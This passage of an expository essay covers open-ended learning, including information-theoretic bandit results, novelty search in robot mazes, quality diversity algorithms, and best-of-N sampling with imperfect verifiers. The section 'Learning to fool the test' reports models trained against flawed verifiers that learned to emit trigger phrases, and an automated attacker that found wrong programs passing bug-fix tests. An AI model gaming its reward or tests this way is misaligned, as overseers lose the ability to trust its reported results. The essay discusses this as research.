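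Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which door is right, which is one bit of information. (Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.)

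They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T turns, grows at least in proportion to T. Rising rewards alone don't make an environment open-ended. If a game pays n pounds to anyone who names the number n, a player can earn any amount without learning anything, and the bit-equivalent stays at zero.

If the number of actions is finite, no environment can be open-ended in this sense. For example, an agent might face ten slot machines, each of which always pays its own fixed amount, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, and therefore an infinite amount of information. But the agent can only use this information to choose one of ten machines, and specifying that choice takes at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats. In general, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed the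 logarithm of the number of actions.

Infinitely many machines do not help if they are unrelated. They are interchangeable before the agent tries any of them, so we can number them in the order in which the agent first pulls them. After T pulls, the agent has tried at most T machines. It can do no better than pick the best of those, and identifying that machine takes at most log T nats of information. After a million pulls the limit is about 14 nats, or 20 bits, and doubling that limit would take a trillion pulls. The limit applies only to useful information, so the reward can still rise slowly if the payouts have no maximum, as the best of a growing number of random draws does. Zhu and Van Roy prove the result for machines whose average payouts are independent draws from one distribution, and they conjecture that independence alone is enough.

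### When discoveries add up

Learning is much faster when one discovery helps with the next. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a student who guesses the digits of π. A teacher rewards a correct sequence and penalizes a wrong one, with larger rewards and penalties for longer sequences. A student who treats every sequence as unrelated to the others has about 10^k sequences of k digits to search. One who finds the first digit, keeps it and moves on to the next needs at most about 10 guesses per digit. In a computer experiment with only two digits, a standard algorithm needed up to 90 guesses, while one that learned the digits in order needed at most 20.

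Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment they call the insatiable linear bandit is open-ended. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About one switch in six has a positive value. On each turn the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Turning on a switch of unknown value lowers the sum by 1 on average. If the agent knows a switch's value and turns it on only when that value is positive, it gains about 1/12 on average. An agent that knows the values of 1,200 switches can therefore gain about 100 per turn.

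Every unit of expected reward in this environment requires at least 2 nats of information. An agent can gather information fast enough for its reward to grow in proportion to time, and the bit-equivalent grows with it. This is possible because a good switch can stay on while the agent looks for others. An agent that knows m switches is choosing among 2^m combinations, and the logarithm of 2^m grows in proportion to m. Unrelated slot machines don't allow this growth, because the agent can play only one at a time and gains nothing from knowing the second-best machine once it knows the best.

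Even in this environment, an agent that tries too many new things at once does badly. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, makes a random guess at all the hidden values, consistent with what it has observed, and then acts as if the guess were true. Infinitely many untried switches get positive guesses, so the algorithm tries to turn them all on, which the rules forbid. Restricting it to the first M switches makes its choices legal, but its expected reward falls without limit as M grows, because most of the untried switches it turns on do harm. If M stays fixed, the agent eventually has nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy therefore widen the range gradually. Each phase lasts twice as long as the one before and covers about twice as many switches, so the agent has time to learn about the new ones.

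### Endless useful information with a ceiling on reward

Rewards in the insatiable linear bandit have no maximum, but an environment can be open-ended even when its rewards are bounded. Zhu and Van Roy show this with a variant in which the agent receives g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum of the values of the switches it has turned on. This reward approaches 1 as x rises but never reaches it. They prove that the variant is still open-ended because earning an average reward of ρ requires at least 2 log(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2 log 2 nats. That minimum is about 3.2 nats for a reward of 0.9, 7.8 for 0.99 and 12.4 for 0.999. Each additional 9 raises the minimum by about 4.6 nats, however many 9s there already are.

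The proof uses an agent that tries one new switch on each turn, then leaves it on only if its value is positive. Without noise, the proof's upper limit on the gap between the agent's average reward and 1 shrinks by a factor of ten about every 40 turns. After 1,000 turns the gap is less than 10^(−24). The agent can keep gathering useful information forever, but everything it learns after turn 1,000 will raise its average reward by less than 10^(−24) in total.

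Whether this counts as unbounded capability depends on how we measure it. The reward can never pass a target of 1. But if the reward is the probability of completing a task, then 1 − ρ is the failure rate, and the number of attempts per failure, 1/(1 − ρ), grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Going from one failure in a hundred attempts to one in a million would matter a great deal for an aircraft and hardly at all for a film recommendation. The bit-equivalent measures how much an agent must know to reach a given reward, but not how much the extra reward matters.

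### What the models leave out

In a bandit problem, an action changes neither the environment nor the choices available later. Actions in real research can change both, since an experiment can use up a sample and a new instrument can make other experiments possible. Zhu and Van Roy say their theory should next cover changing environments and environments with states that actions can alter. Their successful agent also needs a person to specify in advance which switches to consider and when to add more.

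The models also assume a verifier that many real tasks lack. The agent's reward on every turn reflects the true value of its action, with some random noise, and the agent cannot raise it by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. Because the models include only one task, the theorems do not cover transfer to other tasks.

The insatiable bandits also have an endless supply of equally valuable discoveries. No matter how many switches worth turning on the agent has already found, one in six of the rest is also worth turning on. If each switch were instead worth at most half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed twice the maximum value of the first. Zhu and Van Roy prove a related result for Gaussian process bandits, a standard model in which the reward depends on infinitely many unknown components. Under the usual assumptions, the importance of later components shrinks quickly enough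 that their combined importance is finite, so these environments are not open-ended.

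## What happened when search programs were rewarded only for novelty?

Novelty search directly tests whether novelty leads to capability, because it rewards candidates only for being novel. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this "pure" novelty search, to distinguish it from methods that add novelty to an ordinary score. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described the algorithm in 2008. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they compared it with goal-directed search on the same tasks and found that novelty search could reach a goal far more reliably, even though it ignored the goal.

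### How aiming at a goal can fail

A goal-directed search can discard the stepping stones it needs, such as the precursor to wings. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls outwards, so the wearer has to push inwards first to get free.

A task is called deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Suppose a robot is in a dead end 10 units from the goal, with a wall in between, and the only way round passes through a point 60 units from it. Any variant that starts to back out will end up further from the goal and get a lower score, so the search will discard it and keep refining robots that drive into the dead end.

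### The algorithm

Novelty search takes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaces the score. It works as follows.

1. The designer chooses the features that describe a behaviour. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the position where the robot stopped.
2. The program tests each candidate in the population and records its features.
3. It finds the candidate's k nearest neighbours in the behaviour space, among both the current population and the archive. The candidate's novelty score is its average distance from them: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours.
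4. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate goes into the archive.
5. The program breeds the highest scorers, with mutations, and returns to step 2.

With k = 2, for example, a candidate at distances 3 and 5 from its two nearest neighbours scores 4. The same behaviour scores less once similar candidates have accumulated. The archive records behaviours the population has left behind, so returning to them scores little.

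The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley's robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network used these readings to steer it. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close it stopped to the goal, while novelty search scored it by how far it stopped from where other robots had stopped. A third version assigned scores at random. Everything else was the same. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

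On a medium maze, both novelty search and goal-directed search succeeded in all 40 runs, while random selection succeeded in only 21. Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, each a test of one robot, and goal-directed search needed 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move well away from the goal to get round them. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on this maze, while goal-directed search did no better than random selection, succeeding in 3 runs compared with 4.

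Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. The designers defined its behaviour as its position at each second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for those from goal-directed search, and the best robot from each travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. A robot that throws itself forward gains some distance immediately, so a search that rewards distance can get stuck on better ways of falling. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but these soon run out, and then the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

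### Removing two walls

Outer walls enclosed both mazes. To test whether novelty search depended on these walls, Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

In the closed maze, robots run out of new stopping places that are easy to reach. Many crash into the nearest walls, so crashing there soon brings little reward. A robot that steers around those walls can stop somewhere new, and later robots have to get through the next gap. In the open maze, a robot can leave and stop somewhere new just by heading off at a slightly different angle, so it gets rewarded without learning anything about the maze. The novelty score worked the same way in both mazes, but only the closed one made skill necessary for novelty.

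The two-legged robot did not need walls, because gravity had a similar effect. A robot that cannot balance falls near its starting point, so it can reach new ground only by learning to take steps. A wheeled robot on open ground can go a long way without any comparable skill.

Goal-directed search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly worse than novelty search, so the experiment does not support going back to goal-directed search. It doesn't support the idea that novelty is enough either, because novelty search almost always solved the closed maze but almost always failed in the open one. Goal-directed search rarely solved either maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports, from experience, that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

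In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) estimated how much of the space in different mazes a robot could explore without getting nearer to a solution. They counted every area that the robot did not have to cross to reach the goal. This was about 30% of the hard maze, but 99.5% of an open one. Across six mazes, they found that the best ways of combining novelty with a goal-based score succeeded significantly more often than novelty alone.

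### What the robots learned

Walls could help novelty search in two ways. They might merely limit where a robot can stop, so that the search eventually reaches the right place, or they might force robots to acquire skills. To test this, Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, ran novelty search 50 times on the hard maze and took the first robot to solve it in each run. They then moved these robots to a maze more than twice as wide and as long, laid out so that a robot repeating its old route would quickly hit a wall.

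The transferred robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks, including random networks with the same number of neurons. Further evolution in the new maze was also significantly faster when it started from the transferred robots. So they had learned something general about getting around, rather than just memorizing a path.

Robots from goal-directed search did about as well after the move as those from novelty search, with no significant difference. But Velez and Clune had to run goal-directed search 306 times to get 50 robots that could solve the hard maze. Novelty search's advantage was only that it found capable robots more often.

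This is good evidence that novelty can lead to skill in a walled maze. It is weaker evidence about novelty alone, because every transferred robot had also passed a test of capability by being the first in its run to reach the goal. A robot picked at random from the same population might have been much less skilled. The new maze also had walls, so the skills that had helped in the old one were still useful.

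### Choosing the features

An open maze enlarges the behaviour space by adding places to stop. Recording more about each robot also enlarges it. Lehman and Stanley tried this in the closed hard maze, recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial instead of once at the end, so each behaviour consisted of 400 numbers. The search performed about as well as before, even though a robot could now be novel by taking a different route to the same place, which gave the search many more variations to explore.

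Lehman and Stanley think this is because NEAT starts with small networks. Erratic wandering usually takes a complicated network, so the search tries simple, regular behaviours first. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, suggest a different explanation. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions are closely correlated with its final one, so including them in the description may add little. Descriptions based on eight positions did as well there as descriptions based on the final position alone. In the medium maze, where the correlation was lower, the final position alone did better.

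A third, star-shaped maze did not fit the pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, but the final position alone did much worse there. Many robots got stuck in narrow corridors, so robots that had behaved quite differently stopped in almost the same place. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that a robot's route predicted its descendants' success better than its end point did.

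They also ran a simpler test in which the effect of each feature was easy to see. The search had to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. When the point's position was the only feature, this took 63,440 evaluations on average. They then added the positions of three other points that had nothing to do with the task. With these features added, 29 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations, because moving the irrelevant points also counted as novelty.

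Recording less helped only if the designer left out the right things. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so a cell and its mirror image offer the same prospects of reaching the goal. Treating each pair as a single behaviour cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Kistemaker and Whiteson then paired cells across the other diagonal, which made the behaviour space equally small, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This pairing treats the goal and the starting corner as the same behaviour, so a point that reaches the goal is recorded the same way as one that never left the start.

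Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the hard maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with a grid of four squares, novelty search solved the maze consistently. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. This measure didn't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the goal on the correct route, so the search could miss a useful stepping stone.

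Choosing features automatically does not necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared novelty search with random sampling for finding distinct group behaviours in robot swarms. On average, novelty search gave only minimal gains. When ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, supplied the features, random sampling always did better. The paper's tentative explanation is that novelty search led to more behaviours that people found uninteresting, but it still describes the method as potentially useful.

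### An even spread of behaviours

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty Search* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. In a maze, for example, a robot becomes equally likely to stop at any reachable point. This happens because crowded areas earn low scores and empty areas earn high ones, so the population keeps moving into emptier areas until the difference evens out. They support the claim with a model and check it against one classic experiment, but they do not prove it in general.

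Sampling behaviours evenly is an achievement, because a program cannot choose a stopping point and directly produce a robot that will reach it. It can only alter networks and test where the robots go. Sampling networks evenly would be much less useful, since a great many networks just drive the robot into the nearest wall. Novelty search also tends to produce candidates whose offspring behave in more varied ways, according to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020).

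The hard maze is 200 units square, and a robot succeeds if it stops within five units of the goal. That target covers about 79 of the maze's 40,000 square units, or 0.2%, so if robots stopped evenly across the maze, about one in 500 would succeed. Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average in its successful runs, about 70 times as many as an even spread would require. This suggests that most of the evaluations went into finding networks that could reach the far parts of the maze at all. Velez and Clune's robots would have picked up their skills during that same stage.

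Once the robots have spread out evenly, about one in 500 succeeds, however long the search continues. Each new robot may stop at a point where no robot has stopped before, but later generations are no better at reaching the goal than earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley note that the search can go on long after it has solved the maze, producing ever more complex networks that take robots to slightly different places, and they call the result "underwhelming" to a human observer.

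The same calculation helps explain the open maze. If robots could stop anywhere in an area 2,000 units square, the target's share of the area would be 100 times smaller, and only about one robot in 51,000 would hit it. With no boundary, that share can shrink without limit.

How evenly a search covers the possible behaviours also depends on how the program measures distance. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied a search whose possible behaviours lay along a spiral. If distance is measured in a straight line, points on the outer coils are further apart than points near the centre, so they look more novel and the search drifts outwards. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when the program measured distance along the curve and mutations were equally likely to go in either direction.

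A large archive could correct the bias. As it filled with points from the outer coils, those coils no longer counted as new, and the population moved back towards the centre. Archives of up to 200 entries were too small, and consistent success took more than 1,000. But in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, an archive of 250 was enough for novelty search to succeed in all 40 runs. The archive size a search needs therefore varies with the task, and the uniform-sampling result doesn't predict how long a search will take to get where it tends to go.

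Novelty search may not produce novelty forever. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, ran a simplified version in a five-dimensional space with no boundaries. He reports that within 500 generations the archive stopped expanding into new areas, although it kept adding new points. He suggests that the small breeding population was no longer close to the archive's outer edge. But one of his two measures, half the greatest distance between any two archived points, rose, which can happen only if the archive is still spreading. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the search left gaps than that it had run out of new areas to explore.

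### What the designer contributes

Novelty search needs less guidance from the designer than a search that follows detailed intermediate goals. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that the designer has to know which features affect success, but not which values of those features are best. For example, a designer can decide that a robot's position matters without knowing the way through the maze. This is an advantage when the route is deceptive.

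Choosing the features can still take a lot of knowledge. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that good features group together candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success. Nobody can calculate those chances on a realistic problem, and anyone who could would already have the solution. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore warn that finding good features "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself". *Agent Spaces* (2021) likewise concludes that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who chose the features.

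The environment contributes the rest, and some tasks have nothing comparable to walls or gravity. Lehman and Stanley give the example of pattern classification. Suppose a program must sort 100 photographs into cats and dogs, and its behaviour is the list of labels it gives them. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists, nearly all of them useless, and a program that mislabels the photographs in a new way scores as high for novelty as one that gets them right. Lehman and Stanley suggest adding artificial constraints in such cases. They later added a minimal criterion to novelty search and gave any candidate that failed it a novelty score of zero.

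## What does selection add, and what limits it?

Novelty search might do better in the open maze if a test rejected robots that drove away. In principle, selection can do far more. If a search eventually tries every possible solution and its test is always correct, endless novelty is enough to solve any problem that has a solution a computer can check.

### Trying every program

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised such a method, called universal search. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it for problems where we know x and want to find a y such that g(y) = x, where g is quick to compute. For example, x could be a large number, y a pair of its factors, and g multiplication.

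Universal search runs every possible program side by side, giving a program l bits long a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. It applies g to each output and stops at the first one that passes. If some program of length l can find the answer in t steps, including the check, universal search needs at most about 2^l × t steps, even if nobody knows which program that is or why it works.

The factor 2^l limits the use of universal search. Suppose the program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and takes a million steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need up to 40 billion years for the search. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, therefore treats universal search as good theory that nobody can apply in this form.

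Without the check, universal search would be much like the program that prints every string of symbols. The factors of x would appear somewhere in its output, but nothing would distinguish them from every possible wrong answer. The check also has to be fast, because the search repeats it so often. Hutter says universal search is poorly suited to multiplying two large tables of numbers, because he knew of no way to check the product faster than the best method of computing it. His own algorithm looks for proofs that programs are correct, instead of checking their outputs. Its start-up time is enormous, and he says it doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

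Given an endless list of problems with checkable solutions, universal search could eventually solve every one. The number of solved problems would then grow without limit, which is unbounded capability in one sense. But the computation needed per problem would not fall, because the search keeps nothing from one problem to the next.

### Rewards for the steps in between

Practical searches must find answers after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and a perfect verifier doesn't always help. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) showed this with Avida, the simulated world of self-copying programs. The programs competed for processing time, and copying errors changed their code at random. A program ran faster if it read 32-bit strings and output the correct result of certain logic functions.

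The hardest function was EQU, which gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program earned the reward only if all 32 bits were right. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write was 19 instructions long.

In one environment, programs that performed EQU ran 32 times as fast, and eight simpler functions also earned rewards, from twice the speed for the easiest to 16 times for the hardest. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another environment only EQU earned a reward, and none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations tried more genomes, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million in the first environment. They produced more variety but less capability, even though the verifier recognized EQU perfectly. Selection still operated on them, but until EQU appeared it could favour only programs that copied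 themselves more efficiently.

No single stepping stone was essential. Lenski and colleagues set up 36 more environments, each without the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall.

Some of the steps towards EQU were harmful when they occurred. In the population the researchers traced most closely, a mutation destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. The same was true of three of the 23 successful populations. A filter that discarded every program worse than its parent would have blocked those routes.

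Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding functions from which EQU can be built. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good defence of the theory, but it won't reassure anyone who wants to automate discovery. The researchers could reward the simpler functions because they had a complete list of them, ordered by difficulty, and nobody has such a list for an unsolved problem.

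### Adding a filter to novelty

A search can manage without the list by rewarding novelty only among candidates that pass a test. The simplest test is a minimal criterion, like the one Lehman and Stanley added to novelty search. In the open maze, for example, the designer could require robots to stop inside the original boundary. Robots that drove away would then earn nothing, so the rule would replace the missing walls.

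A minimal criterion rejects candidates below a threshold but doesn't reward them for exceeding it. Suppose a program that sorts 100 photographs into cats and dogs has to label at least 60 correctly. There are about 10²⁸ ways to get exactly 60 right, so the search could go on finding new ones more or less forever without reaching 61. But if the criterion is so demanding that nothing in the first population meets it, every candidate scores zero, and selection can't guide the search until one passes by luck.

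Quality diversity algorithms reward improvement as well, but they compare each candidate only with others of its own kind. The best known, MAP-Elites, stores its candidates in a grid. For walking robots it could work like this:

1. The designer chooses some features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, which makes a grid of 100 cells. The designer also chooses a measure of quality, such as speed.
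2. The program picks a stored robot at random, makes a mutated copy and tests it.
3. The copy goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty, or if it is faster than the robot already there. Otherwise the program discards it.
4. The program returns to step 2.

A slow, tall robot survives as long as no other robot of its height and weight is faster. It can then serve as a stepping stone to something better, while slower copies of known designs disappear.

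*Quality Diversity* (2016) explains that the measure of quality matters most when novelty and quality are not aligned. They are aligned in a closed maze, but a robot with a new number of legs doesn't necessarily walk any better. Most published uses of quality diversity algorithms resemble the robot example, so they rely mainly on the measure of quality to produce competence. One such search collected many different ways for a robot to walk, which the robot could use after it was damaged.

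If the tests are exact, no cell in the grid ever gets worse. But 100 cells hold at most 100 robots, and physics limits how fast each can go, so a fixed grid limits both novelty and quality. Adding cells makes room for more kinds of robot but doesn't show which kinds are worth having. The best robot in a cell is also only the best according to the test, and a high score can be misleading. For example, researchers have used MAP-Elites to produce sets of images that fool image-recognition networks.

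### Having a right answer and picking it out

This dependence on the test is easy to measure in language models, because they can produce thousands of different answers to one question. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates two things a system needs. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the model's answers is right, and precision is how reliably the system can pick the right answer from those the model produced.

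Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence of symbols some chance of appearing will reach perfect coverage if it can make unlimited attempts. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, a very small model, Pythia-160M, raised its coverage of a set of mathematics problems from 0.27% to 57%. This counts a problem as solved if any of the 10,000 final answers was right, so it includes lucky guesses. On programming contest problems, where guessing is much harder, every Pythia model still had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts. A verifier can only select from the answers the generator produces, so it could not have found a correct solution to any of these problems.

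A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answers without an answer key, using majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. The method that gained most from the extra attempts picked a right answer for 40.50% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41% with 10,000.

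Results looked much better when the task came with an automatic test. On a set of real software bugs, 250 attempts raised the share a model fixed from 15.9% to 56%. But the same tests were used both to select programs and to score them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

Even a low rate of such mistakes can leave most accepted answers wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right answers pass, but so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the 298 accepted answers are right. With a million attempts, there are 100 times as many right and wrong answers among those accepted, and the proportion is still about 34%.

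Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as attempts increase, so the ceiling is a/s, which in the example is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34. Extra attempts help at first, when the verifier may not have accepted anything to submit, and then stop helping.

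| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance of submitting a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the corresponding formula for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which likewise contains no term for the number of attempts. Only a better generator or a better verifier can raise the chance that an accepted answer is right. If 2% of the attempts were right instead of 1%, an accepted answer would be right about half the time. If 1% were still right but the verifier passed 0.2% of wrong answers instead of 2%, an accepted answer would be right 83% of the time.

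When some problems are easy and others hard, more attempts can make the results worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where a program that passed the standard tests was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit for each of the four models compared was five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made, because too many of their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong.

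### Better generators make more convincing mistakes

The worked example holds the verifier's error rate fixed, but that rate can rise as the system being checked improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without access to the correct solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak model often made mistakes that were easy to spot, such as contradictions. The strong model's wrong answers looked correct because it would miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

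Using a better judge did not solve this. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and barely rose even as the judges got better at solving problems themselves.

Iyengar found the same pattern in tests of computer programs. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest of 17 models and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model's programs are right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong ones pass, while a strong model's are right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong ones pass. If all the right programs pass too, about 15% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3%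 of the strong model's.

Part of the problem can be fixed when the verifier gives a score, because the pass mark can then be set separately for each model. Pass-or-fail tests don't allow this. Iyengar compared two models' wrong answers using 19 reward models. With the same pass mark for both models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's on 16 of the 19. When he set each model's pass mark so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened on only nine, about what chance would produce. Setting the marks this way requires a supply of answers already known to be right.

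### Many judges can share one mistake

Adding more checks works very well if the checks make unrelated mistakes. In the worked example, a second check that also passes 2% of wrong answers would let only 0.04% of them through both checks, and an accepted answer would then be right 96% of the time. But suppose half of the wrong answers that pass the first check would pass any check of the same kind. Then 1% of all wrong answers always get through, and no number of further checks of that kind can make an accepted answer right much more than half the time.

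Han (2026) works out the general theory in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. The wrong answers that survive several checks are the hardest to detect, so each new check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In one simulated case, half of the answers are right and a single check passes 30% of the wrong ones. After ten independent checks, about six in a million accepted answers would be wrong. If the checks were moderately correlated, 1.8% would be wrong, about 3,000 times as many. When checks also reject right answers, adding more checks can eventually make the accepted answers worse.

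Real judges share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent. Iyengar found that asking for nine verdicts instead of one improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points on hard science questions. It added almost nothing on mathematics problems, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges he used.

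Han recommends checks that differ in kind, such as ones that use another model family or another source of evidence. Switching model families may not be enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Running a program or an experiment looks more promising, because the result doesn't depend on language models' judgments.

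### Learning to fool the test

So far the verifier has not affected what the generator produces. In reinforcement learning it does, because training makes the model produce more of whatever was rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the rewards are sometimes wrong, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how common it is.

A model can't learn to cause errors that occur at random, and such errors often do surprisingly little damage. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so this tolerance has limits.

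When something specific triggers a verifier's error, a model trained against that verifier can learn to produce the trigger. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another study, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept phrases that usually open a piece of reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

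A search that tries many different things is well suited to finding such triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for programs known to be wrong that would still pass the tests for real software bugs. It succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with one attempt each, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Because a varied search finds unexpected ways to cheat as well as unexpected solutions, novelty increases both the value of a good verifier and the danger of a flawed one.

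### Mathematics in 2026

Generation and selection work best together in mathematics, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

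The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. With a reliable checker, that rate is high enough, because the failures use only computing time. A checker that passed 2% of the failures would have accepted about 73 false results along with the 372 real ones, and mathematicians would have had to review all of them to tell them apart. Some errors were released anyway, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. A proof checker catches a wrong sign in the steps of a proof.

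As Gupta and Joshi note, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. In one system that translated answers into formal language before proving them, about 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Mathematicians can reduce the risk of a mistranslation by reading the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

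Blind variety contributed little to this success. A universal search given the same 4,000 problems would not have finished yet, whereas OpenAI's model proposed good arguments often enough to make checking them worthwhile. The model also did not have to decide which theorems were worth proving, because it was given a list of problems. A proof checker does not help with that decision, so it would not keep an open-ended search away from the obscure theorems that Hughes and colleagues warn about.

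### When there is no test yet

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if selection drives much of the progress, because a system can generate, test and improve quickly only where testing takes little time or effort. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because progress is harder to see where nobody agrees on how to score it.

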